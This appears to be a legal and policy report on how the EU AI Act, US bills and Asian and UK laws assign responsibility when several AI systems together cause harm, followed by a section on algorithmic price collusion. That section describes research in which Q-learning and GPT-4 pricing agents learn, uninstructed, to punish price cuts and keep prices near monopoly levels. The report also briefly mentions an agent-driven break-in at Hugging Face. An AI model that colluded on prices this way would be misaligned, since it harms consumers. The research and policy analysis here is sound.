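The high-risk duties for the eight listed areas were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first high-risk standard, on quality management, until October 2026.

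European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives this timetable:

- **February 2025:** the first bans on prohibited practices.
- **August 2025:** duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** most remaining rules, including duties to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and the start of enforcement.
- **2 December 2026:** the bans added by the Omnibus.
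- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

In the recruitment case, A's duties under Article 53 already apply. B's duties under Article 16, C's under Article 26, and any D may have under Article 25(4) start in December 2027.

Official guidance on the unclear points is also late. The Commission does not appear to have adopted final high-risk guidelines. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still working on separate guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain. These do not seem to have come out since. B has about a year left to decide whether it needs an agreement with D.

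## What must EU operators do when several systems cause an incident together?

The provider of a high-risk system must take other systems into account when it designs, documents and monitors its own. The provider doesn't have to find out what unrelated firms' systems are doing, and the Act gives it no right to their data. After an incident, it must investigate and report on its own product.

To see how far these duties extend, suppose the network company in the transformer example protects the transformer with an AI control system bought from a supplier. Every minute, the system forecasts the load for the next minute and disconnects some car chargers if the forecast is above 1,000 kW. The supplier trained it on records in which the load never rose by more than 150 kW in a minute.

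On the winter night, the load is 650 kW, so the system forecasts 800 kW at most and does nothing. Then the price drops, the three firms' agents respond within seconds, and the load reaches 1,100 kW before the next forecast. The transformer fails and the patient is injured, as before.

The control system is high-risk because its purpose is to prevent danger in critical infrastructure. The energy agents are still not high-risk. Once the high-risk duties apply, they will fall on the supplier as provider and the network company as deployer, while the three firms whose agents raised the load will have none of them.

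### Where the Act mentions other systems

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It suggests backup and fail-safe plans, among other measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, the article protects a system from outside disruption more than it protects people and other systems from harm the system causes.

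The supplier would still have a real duty, because a grid controller should withstand a sudden jump in load. The supplier could add a fast relay that disconnects chargers at 950 kW, whatever the forecast. The same article would require little of the energy agents even if they were high-risk, because the other fleets did not disrupt their work. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most relevant of Article 15's measures for agents, since accuracy requires a standard for what counts as a correct answer. An agent that charged every car on time and at the lowest price could score perfectly on accuracy and still help cause the blackout.

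Article 72(2), on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This goes further than the Act's definition of monitoring, which mentions only experience with the provider's own systems. If the supplier asked the network company for its load records, it might notice that the load had started to jump on cold evenings when the price fell. It could infer that something was responding to the price, but it would not know whose agents were involved or how many more would soon arrive.

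Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. This works for connections the supplier planned, such as a data feed from household meters. But the energy agents affect the control system only through the load they put on the wire, and a supplier might not think of that as an interaction to document.

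The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left all this wording unchanged. However, it replaced the Commission's power to set a binding template for monitoring plans with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance to explain what an analysis of interaction should contain, but providers would not have to follow it.

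### Managing risks and stopping systems

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, along with any that monitoring reveals. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. This limit is sensible, because the controller's supplier can't redesign another company's charging agent. The supplier can make its own controller react faster or warn the network company about sudden jumps, but Article 9 doesn't require anyone to make the jumps smaller.

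If the energy agents were high-risk, the limit would not excuse their providers, since each could stagger its cars' charging times. If one firm did this so that its fleet never drew more than 100 kW at once, the load would still reach 1,050 kW and the transformer would fail. If all three did so, the load would peak at 950 kW. A duty on each provider can therefore prevent an interaction harm if it binds all of them and specifies how much restraint is enough. Article 9 contains no such figure, and no firm could calculate one alone.

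The rules for model companies address interaction more directly. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for models with systemic risk lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk to consider. A model company could test how several copies of its model behave together, but it would know nothing about the electrical transformer in a particular neighbourhood.

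Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, notice anomalies and interrupt them where appropriate. But a stop button acts on only one system. If an engineer at the network company had pressed the company's stop button during the price drop, it would have switched off the transformer's protection and left all three fleets charging. The engineer would also have had only seconds to react. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people.

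Article 20 requires a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities. If a deployer reported the problem, the provider must investigate together with that deployer. The supplier could retrain its forecasts on data from that night and install the relay, but it cannot correct the energy agents and has no duty to warn the firms that run them.

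### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The definition in Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
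- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

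The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's documentation states. A forecast of 800 kW when the load reached 1,100 kW would probably qualify. The supplier might disagree if it had promised accurate forecasts in its documentation only for rises of up to 150 kW a minute. The energy agents would be harder to fit into these definitions, even if they were high-risk, because each charged its cars as intended.

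The Commission's causal test is easier to apply to several systems. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes also count, for example when a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The cause need not be the only one. Each fleet's 150 kW meets the test, and so does the bad forecast, since the control system would have disconnected chargers if it had predicted 1,100 kW.

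If a fourth energy firm were involved, no fleet would be a but-for cause, because the other three would overload the transformer anyway. If the agents were high-risk, adding the fourth firm could therefore relieve all four providers of the duty to report. An authority might avoid this by arguing that a larger overload destroys the transformer sooner and so changes the concrete form of the harm. It could also rely on the Act itself, which contains no but-for test and requires only that the incident lead to the harm.

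The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 26 September, and it took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins noted that the draft contained many placeholders and expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so it isn't known whether the Commission will change its approach to causation.

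It is also unclear whom Article 73 binds today. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the monitoring and reporting duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. A manufacturer could reply that the Omnibus also postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, so no system is high-risk yet.

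### Does the draft guidance assume a single system?

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the Commission's draft assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They want the Commission to state that interactions between AI systems can cause unexpected behaviour, to cover harm that builds up over many occurrences, and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report incidents. Two of them work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and they made similar points in a response to the Commission's consultation.

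Their claim that the draft assumes only one system will contribute is too strong. Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system" in the singular, but several providers could each have to report an incident that contributed to the same harm. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, so its staff could notice that several reports concern the same blackout.

The criticism is stronger for harm from systems that work as intended. The draft defines incidents by deviations in performance, and all of its examples of indirect causation involve one AI system and a person or organisation that relied on it. Adding an example with two AI systems would be easy. A footnote in the draft already quotes a suitable definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission says it wants to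 align with the OECD where possible. But guidance can only interpret the Act's definition, and a firm could argue that a combination of normally functioning systems is neither an incident nor a malfunction of any of them.

The clearest single-operator wording is in the Act's definition of "widespread infringement". Providers must report a serious incident within two days if it is also a widespread infringement. One form of this requires "the same operator" to commit the infringement in at least three member states at the same time. Three operators that each broke the same rule in a different country would not meet that definition.

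Several examples from Fernández Ashman and colleagues would fall outside Article 73 however the Commission rewrote its guidance. They cite the trading programs in the Flash Crash and the pricing programs of German petrol stations, but neither share trading nor fuel pricing is a listed high-risk use. They also cite a cyberattack in which attackers gave Anthropic's Claude a series of harmless-looking tasks. That example fits better under a separate duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the draft guidance expressly does not cover.

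Reporting is simpler when one company owns all the agents. OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The proposal on outside reports from Fernández Ashman and colleagues is probably their most useful one for interaction harms. In the original transformer example, which has no high-risk system, the Act doesn't require anyone to report the blackout. The network company or a hospital might see the pattern first. Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority about an infringement of the Act, but this is little help if every firm followed the rules.

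### Who would report the blackout?

In the variant with the control system, the patient's injury would count as serious harm to health if it required a hospital stay. The blackout would hardly count as an irreversible disruption. The Commission's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace, and replacing a neighbourhood transformer is much easier.

The supplier might still have nothing to report. Article 73(9) limits reporting to breaches of fundamental-rights duties when the provider of a listed high-risk system is subject to equivalent reporting rules under other EU laws. The Commission's draft applies this limit to all high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, because energy networks already report under EU laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of essential services. On this reading, the supplier would not have to report the blackout, but it would have to report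 a system that consistently cut off poorer neighbourhoods first.

The Act's wording is narrower, because it exempts only providers that are themselves subject to the other laws. The network company probably is, but its software supplier may not be, in which case a literal reading would require the supplier to report the injury. The draft is also not entirely consistent. Another passage explains when a disruption reported under the cybersecurity law also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act, which would matter little if such incidents were exempt.

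The network company, as deployer, must inform the supplier of a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the incident is also significant under the cybersecurity law, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A blackout in one neighbourhood might be too small to qualify. The three energy firms would have no duty to report under Article 73.

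The data and the possible orders are just as unevenly distributed:

| Party | Data it holds | What an authority could order under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The control system's design, training data and test results | Correct, withdraw or recall the system |
| Network company | The total load and the control system's logs | Stop or change its use of the system |
| Each energy firm | Its own agents' instructions and their 150 kW | Probably no change to its agents |

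An authority could act against the supplier even if the control system met every requirement, because Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The Act has no equivalent for compliant systems outside the high-risk class. Its preamble names general product safety law as the fallback for those systems, but an authority would have to show that an agent was an unsafe product even though it worked as advertised.

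Article 73's rules on evidence have the same gap. The supplier must inform the authorities before altering the control system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The energy firms have no such duty, so they could update their agents the next morning and overwrite the settings that an investigator would need to explain the jump.

Different authorities might also supervise the systems involved. Under the European Union's amendments, national authorities still supervise AI in critical infrastructure, while the AI Office alone supervises most agents that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of the energy firms had built its agent this way, the national authority investigating the control system could not order the firm to change the agent. The authority could ask the AI Office to intervene only if it had good reason to suspect an infringement, and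 the firm had committed none.

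## Do AI laws outside the EU also look for one responsible party?

Most AI laws outside the EU also hold one party responsible, though which party varies. California and New York regulate the companies that train frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. Colorado, South Korea and China put duties on whoever develops or offers a particular system, much as the EU does. A few rules apply only after someone is hurt, and these can more easily cover harm from separate systems interacting in use.

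The table applies the main ones to the three energy firms whose agents together overload a transformer.

| Law or proposal | Who must act or pay | Trigger | Effect on the three energy firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models | Training or releasing a model; a serious incident | None, unless they trained such models |
| Colorado's AI law | Developer and deployer | Automated decisions about people, such as hiring | None |
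| AB 316 (California) | Any defendant that developed, modified or used AI | A lawsuit over harm | Each loses one defence |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Developers of frontier models | An unintended action against a third party | Doubtful |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Firms that develop AI or offer it in their services | High-impact uses; very large models | Possible duties, each for its own agents |
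| Agentic AI framework (Singapore) | Organisations that use agents | None, because it is voluntary | Advice only |
| Self-driving vehicle law (Great Britain) | The vehicle's insurer | An accident that the vehicle at least partly caused | None, because it covers only vehicles |

### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as large and has extra duties.

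A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model by the time of release, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General enforces the civil penalties, so an injured person would need some other law to claim compensation.

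Under SB 53, harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to it. A developer therefore can't avoid the law just because other software also contributed.

SB 53's test may handle several causes better than the but-for test in the European Commission's draft guidance. If a fourth energy firm joined the other three, none would be a but-for cause, but each would supply a quarter of the extra load, and an authority could reasonably call that material. SB 53 doesn't define "material", so a developer could also argue that its share made no difference to the outcome.

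The blackout would still fall outside SB 53 because of how the law defines a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. An agent that charges cars when electricity is cheap does none of these things, even if a whole region loses power and hundreds of people die.

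California's legislators chose this narrow focus knowingly. In their findings, they said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and accepted that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. They did not discuss harm caused by many ordinary systems at once.

SB 53 gives members of the public a way to report incidents, which Fernández Ashman and colleagues wanted from the EU. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's, so its staff could notice that two developers and a hospital had described the same event. But the reports cover only critical safety incidents, which don't include a neighbourhood blackout.

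New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers much the same companies and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It too regulates powerful models through the companies that trained them.

Colorado's approach is closer to the EU's. Its 2024 AI law would have required the developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one on automated tools that influence decisions about things like jobs and loans. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. In the recruitment case, the firm that built the ranking agent would be the developer and the hospital would be the deployer. The firm whose licence register returned a blank would be as hard to classify as it is under the EU Act.

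### Why AB 316 doesn't divide liability

A firm that is sued over its agent might argue that the agent acted on its own. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, the airline similarly argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

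*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, recounts that case. The resulting law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has barred that argument in California since January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The committee found no example of a defendant winning with this defence, so the law mostly settles the question before courts have to.

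It changes little else, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence of other parties' fault. The California Legislature responded in September 2025 with amendments clarifying that a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence of anyone else's "comparative fault", meaning their share of the blame.

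AB 316 has no rule for sharing liability among several defendants because its drafters wanted to remove one excuse and leave the rest of California's injury law alone. If the ventilator patient sued in California, none of the energy firms could blame its agent's autonomy. Each could still say that its rivals' agents supplied 300 of the extra 450 kW, and that it could not have known what those agents would do. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, which seems right.

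In a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and similar laws assume a single agent. In the post's example, company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and their interaction causes harm. Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. But under the law's wording, all three seem to lose it, because each developed or used AI.

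Srinivasan's point about evidence is stronger. If nobody recorded what the agents passed to one another, the injured person may be unable to show which of them caused the harm, and the court has little basis for dividing the blame. Srinivasan wants legislators to specify how to allocate liability in such cases. One suggestion is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. That presumption would apply to company X, whose agent chose the others, but it wouldn't help in the transformer case, where there was no coordinating agent.

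The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for states that does address several defendants. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability among those in the value chain of a model that caused harm, so the injured person could recover the whole loss from any liable party.

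A shared chain is easy to find in the recruitment case but harder to find among the three energy firms. If each firm built on a different company's model, they belong to three chains. If all three used the same model, a lawyer could try to argue that they form one chain, but would also have to show that the model caused the blackout.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration has said it would rather rely on liability than on new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules would. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build.

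The White House has also made demands of AI companies itself, rather than leaving everything to the courts. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a new group on advanced AI, told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the group has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes the administration's current approach as amounting to approval of advanced models before release.

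Legal experts quoted by Bloomberg doubt that existing liability law can deal with harm caused by even one agent. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should be held liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and yet "no one could be liable under current law".

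The transformer case is even harder for a policy that relies on lawsuits. Weil's example includes an act that everyone would recognise as wrong, whereas charging a car when the price is low is lawful. The patient's lawyer would have to persuade a court that each firm was careless about what its competitors might do.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Hundreds of agents took part, but OpenAI ran them all, so the state had only one company to sue. Under AB 316, OpenAI can still dispute that the attack was foreseeable. A judgment might clarify what precautions a developer owes to outsiders when its own agents could act together, but it probably wouldn't resolve the harder question of how several developers should share responsibility.

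### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed most on that last point. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, aimed partly to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. Duties such as independent audits and incident reporting varied with the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte.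 Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Most of the measures would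 take 18 months to start. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the current versions.

All these evaluations examine one developer's model. Evaluators could run many copies of it together, or borrow another company's model for a joint test if the law gave them the power. They would still know nothing about a particular neighbourhood's electrical transformer, just like the model companies under the EU's code of practice.

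The SAFE draft's liability rule comes closer to covering interaction harms. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI for the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. The ventilator patient is also a third party, but the rule may not cover that case, because each firm intended its agents to charge the cars and heat the water, and only the combined result was unintended. A court might apply the rule if it looked at the result, but probably not if it looked at each agent's action.

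The rule would also make the model's developer liable, even if another firm runs the agents. If all three fleets used one company's model, the patient would have a single wealthy defendant, which could press its customers to stagger their charging. If the fleets used models from three different companies, the patient would again have several defendants, each responsible for a third of the extra load.

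Two narrower bills concern liability alone. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack, which has no bearing on a power cut. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc's description of the draft. This would remove one of the patient's biggest obstacles, since every firm in the transformer case tested its agents. The patient would still have to connect the harm to a developer's model and answer the argument that the other agents were equally to blame.

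### Asia and the United Kingdom

China's 2023 measures on generative AI hold the provider responsible for the content its service generates, as if the provider had produced it. The provider is whoever offers the service to the public, including through an interface that other firms' software can use. The authorities therefore know whom to contact when a chatbot produces something unlawful, but the rule is much less useful when two lawful services produce a bad result together.

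South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers firms that develop AI and firms that build it into their own products or services. They have extra duties when the AI is "high-impact", meaning that it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights and is used in a listed area, such as energy supply. The EU's corresponding category covers only safety components, so a Korean regulator would have a somewhat better chance of including home-energy agents. The firms could reply that their agents consume electricity and don't supply it. If the regulator won, each firm would have to arrange for people to oversee its own agents and manage the risks of those agents, but not of the combined load.

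Singapore has addressed agents most directly. In January 2026 it published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan calls the first from any government to deal specifically with agents. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, keep named people accountable for them, and test agents both individually and together, because new behaviour can appear when they interact. An organisation that runs several agents can follow this advice fairly easily, but an energy firm that did so would still test only its own agents, not their interactions with other firms' agents.

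The United Kingdom has no general AI act and leaves most questions to existing regulators, but it has special rules for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a single company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. For compensation, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 turns first to the insurer. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person and can then claim from anyone else who is liable. The 2018 Act expressly includes accidents that the vehicle only partly caused.

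If two self-driving cars from different makers swerve to avoid each other and one hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the insurer of either car that helped cause the accident. The cyclist doesn't have to prove that the car's software was defective or its maker careless, so the claim can succeed even if both cars behaved as designed. The full authorisation scheme is not due until the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to apply these rules to a collision of this kind.

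A similar law for home-energy agents would let the ventilator patient claim from the insurer of any of the three fleets. It would be more expensive to run than the law for cars, because a collision usually involves a few insured vehicles that are all at the scene, while a power cut could involve thousands of household devices whose owners have never thought of insuring them.

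## How does competition law treat pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement?

Competition law often can't deal with pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement, because cartel rules prohibit arrangements between firms rather than high prices as such. Experiments and a large study of German petrol stations have found that prices can rise when rival sellers' programs react to one another, even if the sellers haven't arranged it. This is the best-measured case of an outcome that no single operator chose, because economists can record every price in a market and compare those prices with estimates of what competing firms would have charged.

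### Why cartel law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement, for instance by telling each other their planned prices. Under either law, a firm that merely watches its rivals' prices and sets its own in response is usually acting lawfully, even if everyone's prices end up high.

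Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre and earns €500. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 3,000 litres a day from the other, it earns €640 a day until the other responds. Once the other matches the cut, each sells 5,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earns €400. Two owners who understand this may both leave their prices unchanged without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

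There are practical reasons to tolerate price increases that happen without an agreement. A fuel station owner cannot ignore the prices at the station across the road, and a court that ordered the owner to do so would more or less have to set the owner's prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) also point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, so authorities have concentrated on communication between competitors.

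Tacit collusion also seemed fairly rare when people set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) quotes a survey reporting that early laboratory experiments often found it with two human sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. Some later experiments found more of it in larger groups.

### How learning algorithms came to punish price cuts

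Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could reach high prices by themselves. Two simulated firms sold competing products, and each left its pricing to a program that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A program could choose among 15 prices and remember only the two prices from the previous round. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price it might charge next. After every round it revised one estimate:

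new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (this round's profit + δ × the best Q available next round)

Here α is how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the weight on future profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The researchers measured the result by comparing the firms' profits with two benchmarks:

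profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means ordinary competition, and 100% means the firms earned as much as a monopolist who owned both. Across settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. Undercutting was unprofitable because the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average.

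This is good evidence that the programs had learned to retaliate, rather than failed to learn to compete. Programs with no memory, which could not retaliate, priced close to the competitive level. Larger groups also did better than the early experiments with people would suggest. The profit gain was 85% with two firms in the researchers' main example, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The main weakness is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down. At one price a minute, that would take about 19 months, which is longer than most shops would let a program experiment, although prices began to rise much earlier.

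### Margins at German petrol stations

Germany makes petrol stations' prices public, so researchers could track how the stations set prices after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in the stations' pricing.

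Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, describe the method in their article of the same name. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed sharply within four weeks: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to rivals, its response to crude oil prices, and its response to local weather. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

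Stations that chose the software might have raised their margins anyway, perhaps because they had ambitious new managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters might encourage adoption, for example by subsidising it, regardless of the conditions at a particular station.

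On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about 3 cents. Stations in markets where all had adopted were also more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase.

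If the software had only improved demand forecasts, it should have helped isolated stations too. A regulator testing it at an isolated station would have found nothing wrong, much as each energy firm found nothing wrong when it tested its own agents.

The study could have counted stations that changed their pricing by hand as adopters and missed stations whose software set prices much as their managers had. In a 2020 working paper on the same market, Assad and co-authors reported smaller increases, of 9% overall and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. Both papers report increases, but the exact size is less certain than one published figure suggests.

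The researchers also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Fernández Ashman and colleagues use this market as an example of an accountability gap, but the missing information weakens the example because existing law might well cover a supplier that combined data from several stations. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company behaved anticompetitively.

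Prices can rise even without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models competing firms that differ in how often they can change their prices, and finds that simple programs that respond to rivals can raise prices overall. A seller that reprices once a week gains little from cutting its price if it expects a faster rival to undercut it within the hour. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), by MacKay and a co-author, argues that scholars have focused almost exclusively on collusion and overlooked this kind of harm.

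### Language-model pricing agents

Language models don't need 850,000 rounds of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in much the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues had used, for only 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention retaliation, suggest cooperation or reveal that the competitor was also a computer.

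The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. A company lawyer would probably have approved either version. In the first, the researchers repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they noted that undercutting the competitor's price usually means more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

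The agents' notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When they had the agent set prices again, it chose substantially higher ones. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agents.

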